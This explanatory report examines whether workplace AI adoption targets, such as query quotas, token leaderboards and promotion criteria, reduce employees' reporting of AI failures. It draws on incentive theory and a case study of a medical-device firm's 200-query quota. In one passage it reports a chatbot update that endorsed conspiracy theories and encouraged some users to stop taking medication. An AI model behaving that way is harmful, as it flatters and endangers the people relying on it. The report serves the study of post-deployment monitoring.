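# Whether AI adoption targets discourage people from reporting AI failures

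## What adoption targets are and how news of AI failures reaches those who can fix them

An AI adoption target is a level of AI use that an employer asks a person or team to reach. It may be a written quota or just a ranking of heavy users that managers can see. Companies in software, consulting and medical equipment set such targets in 2025 and 2026, often because staff had the tools but did not use them.

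The people who work under an adoption target are often also the first to see an AI tool fail. The provider (the organisation that makes an AI system) tests it before release, but some faults appear only in real work. To find those, the provider and the deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) rely on post-deployment monitoring, which means collecting and studying evidence about how the system behaves in use. Part of that evidence comes from users, who report mistakes, undo them or give up on the tool. The concern is that a target gives users a reason not only to keep using the tool but also not to report its faults, so that use rises while complaints stay few and the faults remain.

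### The forms a target takes

Any target needs a usage metric, a count of how much employees use AI. Some companies count queries, log-ins or days of use. Others count tokens, the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes, each about four characters long.

The plainest kind of adoption target is a quota with a penalty. On 1 March 2025 a large Chinese medical-device company opened an internal AI assistant to its non-production staff, about 5,000 people in sales, research, technical support and administration. On 31 March the chief executive's office ordered each of them to submit at least 200 queries a month. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that employees who missed the quota once would get a formal warning, and those who kept missing it would be fined 200 yuan, about 2 per cent of average monthly pay. KPMG's advisory business in the United States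 instead expects some 10,000 employees to use AI on roughly three-quarters of working days, and People Matters reports that a dashboard lets them compare themselves with their peers. According to Outlook Business, staff have complained that the tracking is inaccurate and that people could inflate their numbers.

Other employers set targets for whole teams. Documents leaked in March 2026 showed that Meta's creative tools organisation wanted 65 per cent of its engineers to write more than 75 per cent of their committed code (code saved and tracked in a project) with AI. The Week's *How aggressive is Mark Zuckerberg's AI-native push for Meta* (2026) reports that a second Meta group aimed for AI to assist with 50 to 80 per cent of coding by February 2026, though the company said it did not track that goal with metrics. Under a team target, engineers have no individual target to meet, but anyone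 who avoids the tool lowers the figure they share with colleagues.

A leaderboard can rank employees' AI use without setting a target. One Meta employee built a ranking of the company's 250 heaviest token users, with titles such as "Token Legend", and took it down in April 2026, two days after the press reported on it. Meta told Munis (2026), in *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete*, that it had not asked for the removal. The company also has an official token dashboard for engineers. Such rankings can influence even people who don't want to win. A Microsoft engineer admitted to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, a newsletter about the software industry, to running up tokens to avoid standing out as a low user. The industry calls this tokenmaxxing, and it is padding when the use serves only to raise the metric.

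Individuals have the most at stake when an adoption target is part of their performance review or a condition of promotion. In February 2026 the consulting firm Accenture told associate directors and senior managers that promotion to leadership would require "regular adoption" of AI, and it began collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins. The Irish Times' *Accenture links top-level promotions to use of its AI tools* (2026) notes exemptions for staff in 12 European countries and in the division that serves the US federal government. Burleigh's *Last year, Accenture trained 550,000 workers in AI* (2026) reports that in 2025 KPMG announced that managers would assess AI use in annual reviews, and Amazon's smart-home business Ring required all applicants for promotion to explain how they use AI. In November 2025 Meta told staff that reviews would cover their "AI-driven impact" from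 2026. Meta explained in the memo that it wanted to recognise people who speed its move to AI, according to HR Grapevine's *Meta to formally review employees' AI performance from 2026* (2025).

These forms overlap. In June 2026 an analyst told SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, that an informal leaderboard can soon become a team goal and then a rated skill in a review. Raw counts have since fallen out of favor. *What is tokenmaxxing?* (Bergmann, 2026), an explainer from IBM, which sells AI services, dates the peak of tokenmaxxing to spring 2026. 404 Media's *Microsoft Tells Engineers ‘Tokenmaxxing Is Not What We Are Optimizing For’* reports that Microsoft has capped what its engineers may spend on AI and told them that maximum use is not the aim. Gizmodo's *Meta Is Reportedly Sending Mixed Messages to Employees on Tokenmaxxing* reports that in early September Meta dropped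 token counts, adoption dashboards and AI use itself from its review criteria, and that some employees told reporters they were relieved.

Counting tokens less does not necessarily reduce the pressure to use AI. The security company Mimecast says it does not reward staff for how much they use AI, but its managers weigh AI in performance reviews and receive regular automated reports on each employee's use. In *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), an executive says that people who do not adopt an "AI-native mindset" would drift towards a rating below expectations. If a Mimecast employee lost faith in a tool and stopped using it, the manager's report would presumably show the drop in use.

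### Why employers push

Employers argue that many employees won't start using AI without a push. In the first month after the medical-device company released its assistant, only 14.8 per cent of employees submitted a query. In April, the first month of the quota, another 31.2 per cent used it for the first time. Gong and colleagues don't claim that the quota caused this rise, because it applied to the whole company at once and left no comparison group, but a rise of that size straight after the order is hard to explain otherwise. Executives at the large accounting firms told the Financial Times that senior managers and partners were harder to persuade than junior staff. CIBC, a Canadian bank, says that getting everyone to use AI equally is by far the hardest part of its AI team's job, and it has recruited more than 1,000 advanced users to teach their colleagues.

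In *Finding balance in the era of tokenmaxxing*, written for DORA, a research programme on software teams, Conaway (2026) argues against token leaderboards but accepts that a team cannot benefit from tools it never tries. The article also cites DORA's finding that about 30 per cent of developers trust AI output "a little" or "not at all", which complicates the employers' case. Developers may be reluctant because of habit, fear for their jobs, or experience of the tool getting things wrong, and a low usage figure does not distinguish between these reasons.

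### Six channels and one wrong invoice

A feedback channel is any way that someone who can fix or withdraw an AI system learns of its failures. Suppose a wholesaler's billing office uses an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as answering questions. A customer orders goods for €4,150, but the agent fills in an invoice for €4,510 and queues it for a clerk to approve. The wholesaler, as deployer, could add a check or take the agent off billing, and the provider could correct the fault for all its customers, but each can act only after hearing about the swapped digits.

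*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) argues that many of the most consequential failures of deployed AI look plausible enough for users to overlook, and that they quickly grow from a small misreading into a changed record once a system can act. It is a perspective paper and doesn't estimate how common such failures are.

An error report is a deliberate message from a user that the AI did something wrong. For example, a clerk compares an invoice with the order, spots a difference and writes to the IT desk. Error reports can carry more information than any other channel, because the message can include the right figure, the wrong one and the order behind them. They also take the most effort. The clerk has to notice the fault, know where to write, and spend ten minutes reporting something that takes ten seconds to correct. Somebody at the IT desk then has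 to read the message and pass it on. Error reports miss the mistakes that nobody notices and those that people fix without reporting. The reporting rate is the share of noticed failures that someone reports, and underreporting is the shortfall from 100%.

Giving a rating takes less effort, but when the clerk clicks a thumbs-down, the provider learns only that one user disliked one result, not that the amount was wrong. The button usually appears when the job finishes, so a clerk who discovers the error a week later is unlikely to go back and click it. When an agent works through a batch overnight, there may be nobody there to rate the results when it finishes.

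Implicit signals are behaviour from which an analyst can infer a failure without a report. The clerk retypes the amount, runs the agent again on the same order, or returns to making invoices by hand. The clerk doesn't have to intend to inform anyone, but someone has to collect the traces and guess at the cause. Young (2026) points out in *Adoption Telemetry* that monitoring software records falling use but not the kind of failure behind it. Usage dashboards can also be slow to show the decline. Microsoft's Copilot dashboard counts anyone who has performed one intentional action in the past 28 days as active, so a clerk who tried the tool once and gave up would remain an active user for four weeks.

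Adoption targets interfere most directly with usage data as a sign of AI failures. A clerk who has to meet a usage quota cannot show distrust of a tool by no longer using it. Repeated queries also become ambiguous, because the clerk may be trying again after a bad answer or adding queries to meet the quota.

An override is a human decision to stop, reverse or replace what the system is doing. For example, the clerk rejects the invoice before it goes out, or cancels it afterwards. An override requires a pause in the process and a clerk with the time and authority to say no. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that reviewers who lack both time and authority can still count as human oversight on paper. They add that a long run of unchanged approvals may mean that the system is good or that the review is only a formality, and that it's impossible to tell which from the approvals alone. The agent's own record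 may also miss an override, and still show an approved invoice after the clerk has corrected the amount in the accounting program.

Suppose the invoice does go out and the customer complains. A manager can then open an incident review, in which staff reconstruct what happened and why. Someone has to decide that the event deserves a review, and the people involved have to be candid. A €360 overcharge will rarely lead to one; the office just refunds the money. Near misses, such as the invoice that the clerk caught in time, also tend to go unreviewed. Reviews start late, when the agent may already have swapped digits on other customers' invoices.

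Automatic logs require no work from the clerk. The software records that the agent opened the order, entered 4,510 and submitted the form. But engineers have to set up the logging, and someone has to search the logs and know what to look for, because a wrong amount looks like any other entry until a person or a program compares it with the order. The usage metric counts the faulty invoice as one more use.

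A company can also keep logs without reading them. The medical-device company stored the full text and time of every query, but headquarters reviewed neither usage nor query content before halving the quota in July 2025. It made the cut because branches had passed on complaints that 200 queries took too long. So employees under a penalty did complain, and management listened, but those complaints were about the quota. It is unclear from this episode whether employees were as forthcoming about wrong answers.

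Young recommends keeping usage data at the team level, arguing that scoring individuals erodes the trust that honest data depends on. This is a consultant's design principle, not a finding, but it describes the difficulty well, because employers often grade workers using the same logs that could reveal a failing AI agent.

### The claim in four links

The argument that targets weaken these channels has four links.

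1. The target changes how people use the tool.
2. It makes reporting a failure, or avoiding the tool, costlier for the person who notices the failure.
3. Fewer signals of failure arrive.
4. Failures last longer before someone fixes or withdraws the system.

In the billing office example, the clerk's review depends partly on AI use, so the clerk lets the agent draft every invoice, since doing any by hand would lower the count. Reporting the swapped digits would take time and might look like resistance to a tool the manager is promoting, so the clerk corrects the figure and says nothing. The wholesaler sees heavy use and no complaints, and the provider's other customers keep receiving swapped digits.

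Two older observations about measurement support the idea that a target changes behaviour. The British economist Charles Goodhart put forward Goodhart's law in 1975 in a discussion of monetary policy. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once authorities use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular wording in 1997, that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. Campbell's law, from a 1976 paper by the American psychologist Donald Campbell on evaluating social programmes, holds that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for decisions, the more prone it becomes to corruption and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor.

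Goodhart's law explains gaming, which means raising a measured number without producing what it was meant to show. Conaway cites reports of developers who set agents to work on nonsense projects to keep their token use above the company average. Campbell's law is more relevant to whether targets discourage reporting, because it covers damage to the process as well as to the number. Neither law establishes that people will hide errors, since an engineer can inflate a token count and still report every bug.

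We therefore need separate evidence on whether people suffer for speaking up, and press reports offer only hints. Two people criticised Accenture's tools anonymously to the Financial Times, calling some of them "broken slop generators". At least one was not directly subject to the promotion rule, and the newspaper did not report whether anyone had told Accenture the same thing.

Adoption targets could plausibly also increase the number of AI failures reported. Meta has asked thousands of engineers to make at least one code change a week with its in-house coding agent. According to Mann's *How Meta Plans to Close the Gap with Anthropic and OpenAI*, the purpose is to improve the company's models. When more people use a tool, more people run into its faults, so the number of reports could rise even if people report a smaller share of the faults they find.

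No known study traces an adoption target through to a failure that lasted longer because of it, and the cases below test different parts of that chain. The medical-device company's query logs show how a quota changes use. Amazon combined a weekly target with a leaderboard and also had outages, so the target may have made failures last longer, but the case doesn't establish that it did. Surveys of workers provide evidence about the risks they take when they report an AI error or stop using a tool. Injury records under safety bonuses show what happens to reports when workers can earn a bonus by staying silent, though AI plays no part in those workplaces. The cases of hospital barcode scanning and self-driving tests concern workarounds and overrides, which can reveal a fault even when nobody writes a report.

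## Why a usage target could reduce error reports: the argument and a worked example

The billing clerk who corrects a swapped digit without reporting it may lack the time, or may decide that a report isn't worth the trouble. Economists have modelled how rewarding one task draws time away from another, and management researchers have studied why employees keep quiet. Neither group was studying AI tools, but their work explains how a usage target could reduce error reports to the IT desk.

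### Paying for one task when the job has two

The economic argument comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which opens with a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Similarly, factory workers paid by the piece produce more, but quality may drop, or they may neglect the machines because they have no reason to look after them. Pay of this kind changes how people divide their attention as well as how hard they work.

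In the model, a worker decides how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a private cost. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus proportional to the results it can measure. The worker adds effort to a task until the last bit costs as much as it earns. Suppose the employer can measure task 1 but not task 2, and the worker does some of both. The best bonus rate for task 1, α, is then:

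α = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + ρσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ are how quickly extra effort on a task gets harder as the worker does more of that task, and C₁₂ is how quickly it gets harder as the worker does more of the other. The denominator shrinks the bonus when the worker dislikes risk (ρ) and the measurement is noisy (σ²). For adoption targets, the numerator matters more. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the employer should cut the bonus on the measured task by an amount that grows with the value of the unmeasured one. If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the best bonus is zero or negative.

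Holmstrom and Milgrom also give an example without a formula. A homeowner hires a contractor and can measure whether the job finishes on time, but not how much care the contractor takes. Suppose the job is worthless without some care, the contractor can move hours freely between speed and care, and he will work a certain number of hours for a fixed wage. If the homeowner offers a bonus for speed, the contractor earns more for every hour he moves from care to speed, so he takes no care. If the homeowner penalizes speed, he never finishes. With a fixed wage, he has no reason to favor either and will split his hours as the homeowner asks. The fixed wage is therefore best, even for a contractor who doesn't mind risk.

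In the billing office, the employer measures AI use but mostly doesn't measure invoice checking or fault reporting. The contractor result is too extreme to apply fully here, since a billing office keeps some value when clerks stop writing to the IT desk. A quota also differs from a proportional bonus, because a clerk who reaches 200 queries by the twentieth of the month gains nothing from the next one and then has as much time for reports as before the quota existed. A leaderboard has no such ceiling, so on this argument it should draw clerks' attention away from checking for more of the month.

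A usage target can also have the opposite effect. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive. A clerk who works with the agent every day may learn that it tends to swap digits in four-figure amounts, and may check those amounts faster than an occasional user would. This only happens if the clerk uses the agent for actual invoice work, because unrelated prompts sent to meet a quota don't teach the clerk how it handles invoices.

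The management scholar Steven Kerr had made a simpler complaint in 1975, in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. In one of his examples, universities hope that professors will teach well but reward them for publishing. Holmstrom and Milgrom describe an employer who understands the trade-off and sets pay accordingly, whereas Kerr's managers haven't noticed that they reward something other than what they want. An employer with an adoption target probably hopes for better work and honest reports about the tool, but it rewards queries.

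Holmstrom and Milgrom's main remedy is to split the work into two jobs, one with strong incentives for the tasks the employer can easily measure, and one without such incentives for the rest. A billing office could exempt one clerk from the target and assign that clerk to check the agent's invoices. The office would then depend on one person for most of its error reports, and colleagues who still had a target might feel that errors were no longer their responsibility.

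### When a report is worth making

In the multitask model a report is just another piece of work, but in an office it can also change what a manager thinks of the person who makes it. A simple rule covers both. A user who has noticed a failure reports it if

p · b > c + t

where p is the chance that the report leads to a fix, b is the value of that fix to the user, c is the time and effort of reporting, and t is the expected harm to the user's standing. All four are the user's own estimates, which may be wrong.

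This invented example measures everything in minutes of the clerk's time. A fix would save the clerk 60 minutes of retyping, and the clerk puts the chance of getting one at 40 per cent, so the expected gain from a report is 24 minutes. Writing it takes 10 minutes, and the clerk would give up another 5 to avoid annoying the manager. Since 24 is more than 15, the clerk reports. Then the office adopts a target. The chance of a fix falls to 30 per cent, writing the report takes 14 minutes, and the clerk would now give up 12 minutes to avoid annoying the manager. The expected gain is now 18 minutes, which is less than the total of 26, so the clerk doesn't report. Any two of these three changes would have been enough to stop the report, but one alone would not.

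People can be put off reporting even when it takes little time. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied nine weeks of logs from 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google. The developers could rate any answer with one click but rated only about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6 per cent. Nam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of motivation to interrupt work. A quota would increase c, because time spent on a report would delay the queries the clerk still has to submit.

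Doctors also seldom leave feedback on an AI tool, even when using it is optional. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (Dai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined a US hospital system where doctors could choose to use software that writes up their appointments. Doctors left written feedback on 467 of 50,123 appointments, and 415 of the 470 doctors left none. The errors they reported included wrong drug names and doses, and conditions that the patients did not have. Dai and colleagues warn that there may be safety concerns even where there is no feedback, since doctors may correct an error without reporting it. Adoption targets therefore probably don't explain most silence about AI mistakes, and a target that discouraged reports would lower a reporting rate that was already low.

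The best general evidence on t comes from interviews about silence at work. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. The reason they gave most often was fear that others would see or label them negatively. All 40 were part-time business students at one university, so the proportion may not hold for other workers.

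About a quarter of the interviewees felt they could speak up only to certain people or only about certain issues, a finding that may matter more for AI. Most of these could discuss a particular task or project but not wider problems with the organisation. A complaint about a wrong invoice is about a task, but it can sound like an objection to company policy once the chief executive has announced a target for using the AI agent that produced the invoice. Milliken and colleagues also review older studies in which employees who hoped for promotion were the most likely to filter what they told their superiors, though they call that evidence inconsistent. If it holds, linking promotion to AI use, as Accenture has done, would put the most pressure on the employees who already have the most reason to stay quiet.

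Two studies suggest that concern for standing affects how people behave around AI. In an experiment described in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers sorted items into categories and could revise their answers after seeing an AI recommendation. They relied on the AI 14 per cent less when a human-resources evaluator could see them doing so, apparently because they feared looking too dependent on it. An adoption target gives staff the opposite fear, and the experiment measured reliance, not error reports. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) is more relevant. Knowledge workers in that study were wary of sharing their opinions and experiences of generative AI with colleagues who might judge them, and the paper argues that such concealment makes it harder for an organisation to detect errors. Neither study shows that a target raises t. Surveys of workers under pressure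 to use AI offer more direct evidence on that question.

Managers influence p, the chance of a fix. A manager who has to raise adoption may mistake a complaint about swapped digits for reluctance to use AI and not pass it on. One of Milliken and colleagues' interviewees said, "If you question certain processes, they made it sound like you were complaining." Such a dismissal lowers p and raises t, and it can affect people who never complained. Morrison and Milliken had earlier proposed that employees learn from one another whether speaking up is dangerous or futile. If so, a whole team might stop reporting after seeing one colleague's complaint dismissed.

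### From one clerk to a count of reports

The number of reports that an organisation receives depends on how much people use the tool as well as on how willing they are to report. A simple formula combines them:

reports = U(1 − g) · e · n · r

U is the number of logged uses and g is the share of them that is padding, so U(1 − g) is the number of real uses. The failure rate e is the share of real uses in which the AI gets something wrong, n is the chance that the user notices, and r is the reporting rate. Padding can also produce wrong answers, but the formula leaves them out because nobody relies on them.

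The figures below are invented. They describe a month before an adoption target and a month after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logged uses (U) | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Padding share (g) | 0% | 30% |
| Failure rate (e) | 5% | 5% |
| Chance of noticing (n) | 60% | 50% |
| Reporting rate (r) | 20% | 10% |
| Real uses | 10,000 | 21,000 |
| Failures | 500 | 1,050 |
| Failures that users notice | 300 | 525 |
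| Reports | 60 | about 53 |
| Failures that nobody reports | 440 | about 997 |

Failures slightly more than double, while the number of reports drops a little. Reports per logged use fall by about 71 per cent, from 0.6 per cent to about 0.18 per cent. The tool's failure rate hasn't changed, but a manager who sees only the usage log and the reports would find three times as much use and far fewer reports per use, and could easily conclude that the tool had improved.

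Three changes produce that 71 per cent drop. Only 70 per cent of logged uses are real, because the rest are padding. Hurried users notice five failures in ten instead of six, which is 83 per cent of the old rate. They also report half as many of the failures they notice. Multiplying 0.7 by 0.83 by 0.5 gives about 0.29, so reports per logged use fall to 29 per cent of their old level. Padding alone would have cut reports per logged use by 30 per cent, even if users had noticed and reported failures at the old rates. An organisation that wants to know whether people are reporting less should therefore remove padding from the log before calculating reports per use.

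The starting level of 0.6 reports per 100 uses is close to the share of Google turns that developers rated and the share of hospital appointments that drew written feedback, although both of those include comments that weren't about errors. The padding share is close to the 31 per cent of queries that Gong and colleagues classed as repeated or off-task under the medical-device company's 200-query quota. The falls in n and r are guesses, and so is the constant failure rate. New users might raise e by giving the agent jobs that it does badly, or lower it by giving it mostly easy ones.

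### How little silence proves

Suppose one fault, such as swapped digits in amounts over €4,000, occurs ten times in a month. Each occurrence has a chance n·r of producing a report. If the occurrences are independent, the chance that all ten go unreported is (1 − nr)¹⁰. That chance is about 28 per cent before the target, when n·r is 12 per cent, and about 60 per cent after it, when n·r is 5 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of at least one report, the office would need the fault to occur 24 times before the target and 59 times after it.

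The same arithmetic can set an upper limit on how common an unreported problem might be. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, apply it to organisations that write rules for AI systems and wait to see whether new cases reveal a consideration the rules left out. If each case has a chance q of revealing one, the probability that T cases reveal none is (1 − q)ᵀ. After T cases with no discovery, one can be 95 per cent confident that q is no higher than about 3/T.

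In the billing office, 1,000 real uses without a report would put the rate of reported failures below about 0.3 per cent. To get a limit on the rate of all failures, the manager has to divide that figure by n·r, the share of failures that users both notice and report, which gives 2.5 per cent before the target and 6 per cent after it. If the 1,000 uses come from the log and 30 per cent of them are padding, only 700 are real and the limit rises to about 8.6 per cent. A manager who didn't know that users were noticing less, reporting less of what they noticed and padding more would still believe the limit was 2.5 per cent.

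Li and Zhao say their bound becomes invalid if people don't report incidents, and they call the result "silence-induced false stability". An organisation stops receiving reports of new failures because people have become less candid, but it takes this to mean that its picture of the AI's limits is complete. The paper proposes a framework and does not test it, so it doesn't estimate how often this happens.

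Assuming that each failure is reported independently is also optimistic. In the hospital system, one doctor wrote 151 of the 467 comments, and most doctors wrote none. Suppose the office's reporting rate of 20 per cent means that one clerk in five reports every failure they notice and the other four report none. If the same clerk handles all ten invoices with swapped amounts, the chance that nobody reports the fault before the target is about 80 per cent, rather than 28 per cent. After the target, with one clerk in ten reporting, it is about 90 per cent. Faults confined to one customer, product or department are therefore the easiest to miss, however many people use the tool elsewhere.

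### More witnesses, more complaints and automatic logs

The extra users that a target brings can make up for a lower reporting rate. In the example, real use grows to 2.1 times its old level, so the number of reports falls only if n·r drops below about 48 per cent of its old value. It drops to 42 per cent, just low enough. If the reporting rate had fallen to 12 per cent instead of 10, the office would have received 63 reports, more than before the target. The claim that targets reduce the total number of reports is therefore fragile, and a rise in reports does not show that staff are as candid as they were.

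Large numbers of users can expose a fault that testing missed. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, cite an April 2025 update to ChatGPT, after which the chatbot endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. OpenAI had not identified the problem in advance, but many users complained on social media, and the company withdrew the update about a week later. This fault appeared to affect nearly everyone and made for entertaining posts, whereas the paper notes that many serious flaws affect few people and would never spread on social media. The users were also mostly complaining about a product in public and did not have a manager to please.

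Even when extra users keep the number of reports up, more can go wrong before the first report. With n·r at 12 per cent, the first report of a fault comes on average at about its eighth occurrence. At 5 per cent it comes at the twentieth, and in the variant where the office receives 63 reports, at about the seventeenth. In that variant, the IT desk hears of the fault slightly sooner than it did before the target, but by then twice as many customers have received a wrong invoice.

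People who have to use a tool may also complain about it more. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in 1970 that dissatisfied people can leave ("exit") or speak up ("voice"). Under a quota, some users who would have quietly stopped using the tool may complain instead. Forced use raises b, because the clerk will meet the same fault again next week. In the earlier example, the clerk stayed silent under the target when a fix was worth 60 minutes. If forced use made the fix worth more than about 87 minutes, the clerk would report the fault. This seems most likely for faults that waste the user's own time. The clerk has little reason to complain about a swapped digit that takes ten seconds to correct, or one that only the customer will notice, however often the agent runs. Milliken and colleagues also cite research on Hirschman's model in which dissatisfied employees often did not speak up.

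Automatic logs don't depend on people volunteering reports. At Google, Nam and colleagues used a language model to detect signs of satisfaction or frustration in developers' prompts. It found one or the other in about 8 per cent of turns, more than 13 times the share that developers had rated. On a sample that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them 75 per cent of the time overall and 85 per cent for negative prompts. A developer who types "this doesn't work" to a coding assistant isn't criticising company policy to a manager, so t should be close to zero, at least while nobody uses the prompts in a performance review.

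This method makes up for a low r but does little about a low n. Nam and colleagues acknowledge that a user may be satisfied with an answer that is plausible but subtly wrong, and a clerk who doesn't spot the swapped digits will sound satisfied too. A program that compares every invoice with its order wouldn't depend on clerks to notice or report errors, and AI companies already run automatic monitors on their own agents. But someone first has to know that the amounts need comparing, and in many offices the first person to discover this will be a clerk who has a quota to meet.

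## A medical-device company that required 200 AI queries a month

Gong and four other economists at the University of Hong Kong obtained the Chinese medical-device company's query logs for March to December 2025. The logs included the full text of the queries, so they could see what people asked the assistant to reach the 200-query target, as well as how often they used it.

The company employs about 9,000 people in 46 branches. It built the assistant on language models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and trained them further on its own technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. The assistant let a salesperson prepare for a hospital visit in about ten minutes instead of 40 to 60, and let an engineer look up a competitor's product without searching through scattered documents.

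The 200-yuan fine for repeatedly missing the quota was about 7 per cent of the average employee's monthly performance pay. *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026), an earlier case note on the same firm, puts the threshold for a warning at 180 queries, slightly below the quota.

In July the chief executive's office lowered the target to 100, but it did so in a memo, without the formal notice that had introduced the quota. Some branches treated the memo as a new rule, while others took it for a guideline and waited for confirmation. The study covers 42 branches, leaving out four very small ones. Nineteen of the 42 switched to the new target in July and eight more by December. The other 15 were still enforcing 200 queries at the end of the year. The assistant displayed each person's running count but not the target, so staff relied on their local human-resources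 team for that number.

### Sorting the queries

The researchers counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one the same employee had already submitted that month. They also had a language model, DeepSeek-V4 Pro, label each query as clearly work-related, weakly work-related, or personal and off-task. They gave the model the text of the query and the employee's position, branch and department, but not the date or the target in force. The examples of off-task queries in its instructions included a request for a groom's wedding speech and a question about whether an air fryer destroys the omega-3 in fish.

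To check the labels, three people independently sorted 1,000 randomly chosen queries. The model's labels agreed with the human majority at a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. A second method, which measured how close each query's wording was to descriptions of the firm and the employee's job, gave similar results. The labels therefore seem to be a reliable guide to what a query was about, but they don't measure whether the employee needed the answer or whether it was right.

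### What the quota achieved and what it inflated

The quota brought in many people who had ignored the assistant. The share of staff who had tried it rose from 14.8 per cent at the end of March to 59.1 per cent at the end of June. The study has no comparison group for this rise, but an experiment elsewhere supports attributing it to the quota. CUHK Business School's *Can force adoption solve AI resistance?* describes how researchers split 171 sales staff at a Chinese online education company into three groups for three weeks. One group had to use an AI tool for choosing trial-class teachers, one could not use it, and one could choose. Afterwards, those who had been required to use the tool used it almost 16 per cent more than the control group, according to Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI*, written by one of the researchers. The effect did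 not fade, and it was strongest among those whose sales had improved most while using the tool.

At the medical-device company, about 41 per cent of staff had not submitted a single query after three months under the quota. The study doesn't report how many people the company warned or fined, so it is hard to judge how seriously staff took the threat.

Employees who did use the assistant often aimed for the required 200 queries. In 12 per cent of the months in which an employee used it at all, they made exactly 200 queries, and in 95 per cent they made no more than 220. Each working day in the first half of the month accounted for about 3 per cent of the month's queries, but each of the last few days accounted for 7 or 8 per cent. People who used the assistant only when their work called for it would have little reason to make more queries at the end of the month or to stop at exactly 200.

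Under the 200-query target, 31 per cent of queries were repeated or off-task. If all of these were padding, they alone would cut error reports per logged use by 31 per cent.

The true padding share could be higher or lower. The test for repeats misses employees who change one word before resubmitting a question, or who fill the quota with dull but plausible questions about medical devices. But some exact repeats will have been honest second attempts, and some off-task questions may have come from people learning what the assistant could do.

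### What disappeared when the target fell

The confusion over the memo gave the researchers a way to find out what the higher target had been producing. They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change among employees whose branch had switched to 100 queries with the change over the same months among employees still under the old target. The model is

Y = α + λ + β · L + ε

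Y is an outcome for one employee in one month, such as the number of queries. α is that employee's usual level, and λ is whatever affected the whole company that month. L is 1 if the employee's branch has switched to the lower target and 0 if it hasn't, and ε is the unexplained remainder. β is the effect of the lower target, provided the branches would otherwise have followed similar paths. They had done so before the switch, and neither a branch's size nor its earlier AI use predicted when it switched.

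The lower target cut use by 28.7 queries per person per month, or 30 per cent of the average. About 26 of those were repeated or off-task. Work-related queries fell by 2.7, which is not statistically significant, although the data are also compatible with a drop of up to 14 a month. The most job-specific queries, about a concrete product and a particular customer or problem, rose by 11.5.

These averages combine two groups that behaved differently. Employees who had come within 20 queries of the old target in at least one month dropped about 39 repeated or off-task queries and about 20 work-related ones. Everyone else dropped 13 repeated or off-task queries and added 14 work-related ones. Some of the 20 work-related queries that the first group dropped were probably filler phrased in business language, which would mean that the 31 per cent figure understates the padding, but others may have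 been useful work that employees did only because of the higher target.

A simple comparison of the two periods also shows that people kept aiming at the target but more of them went past it.

| | Target of 200 | Target of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Months of use that ended exactly on the target | 12% | 11% |
| Months of use more than 10% above the target | 5% | 25% |
| Queries that were repeated or off-task | 31% | 18% |

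The middle row matters for monitoring because queries beyond the quota are voluntary, so they help show whether an employee finds the tool worth using. Under the 200-query target, almost everyone stopped at or before 200, so a manager could hardly tell from the counts who valued the assistant and who had given up on it. Under the 100-query target, a quarter of the counts clearly included voluntary queries. A manager could watch for a sudden drop in those queries, for example after a software update, that the total might conceal.

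The education company's mandate lasted three weeks. Staff could then stop using the tool, and those who had gained less from it used it less. The medical-device company never lifted its quota during the study, so all use was voluntary only in the first month, when hardly anyone had tried the assistant.

### The sales result

Individual sales figures were available for just over 500 employees in eight branches. After the target fell, their monthly sales rose by 7 per cent, while their use of the assistant dropped by about 30 queries. A manager looking only at the usage count would have thought the change was a setback.

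The estimate is based on only eight branches, so the gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 15 per cent, though the estimate stayed close to 7 per cent whichever branch the researchers left out. The 500 employees were a minority of a sales force of more than 2,000, and the study has no performance data for engineers, technical support or administrators.

The cause is even less certain. Less padding leaves more time for selling, and each extra repeated or off-task query was associated with about 0.025 per cent lower sales. But sales staff cut only about 28 such queries a month, which on that correlation would account for a gain of 0.7 per cent, a tenth of what the study found. The rest might come from better use of the assistant, less disruption at the end of the month, or something else that changed in the branches that switched. Gong and colleagues say their data can't separate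 the possible explanations. Their earlier case note reported that a high total number of queries was associated with lower sales, but in the September paper that relationship is too weak to distinguish from chance. It is therefore plausible that padding took time from real work, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that padding took place.

### When a repeated question stops meaning a bad answer

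A repeated question is ordinarily one of the most common hints that an assistant has failed, but an employee with a quota may repeat a question just to meet it. For *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) read a sample of chatbot conversations and found 101 pieces of feedback. The most common type, with 37 cases, was a user repeating or rephrasing a request.

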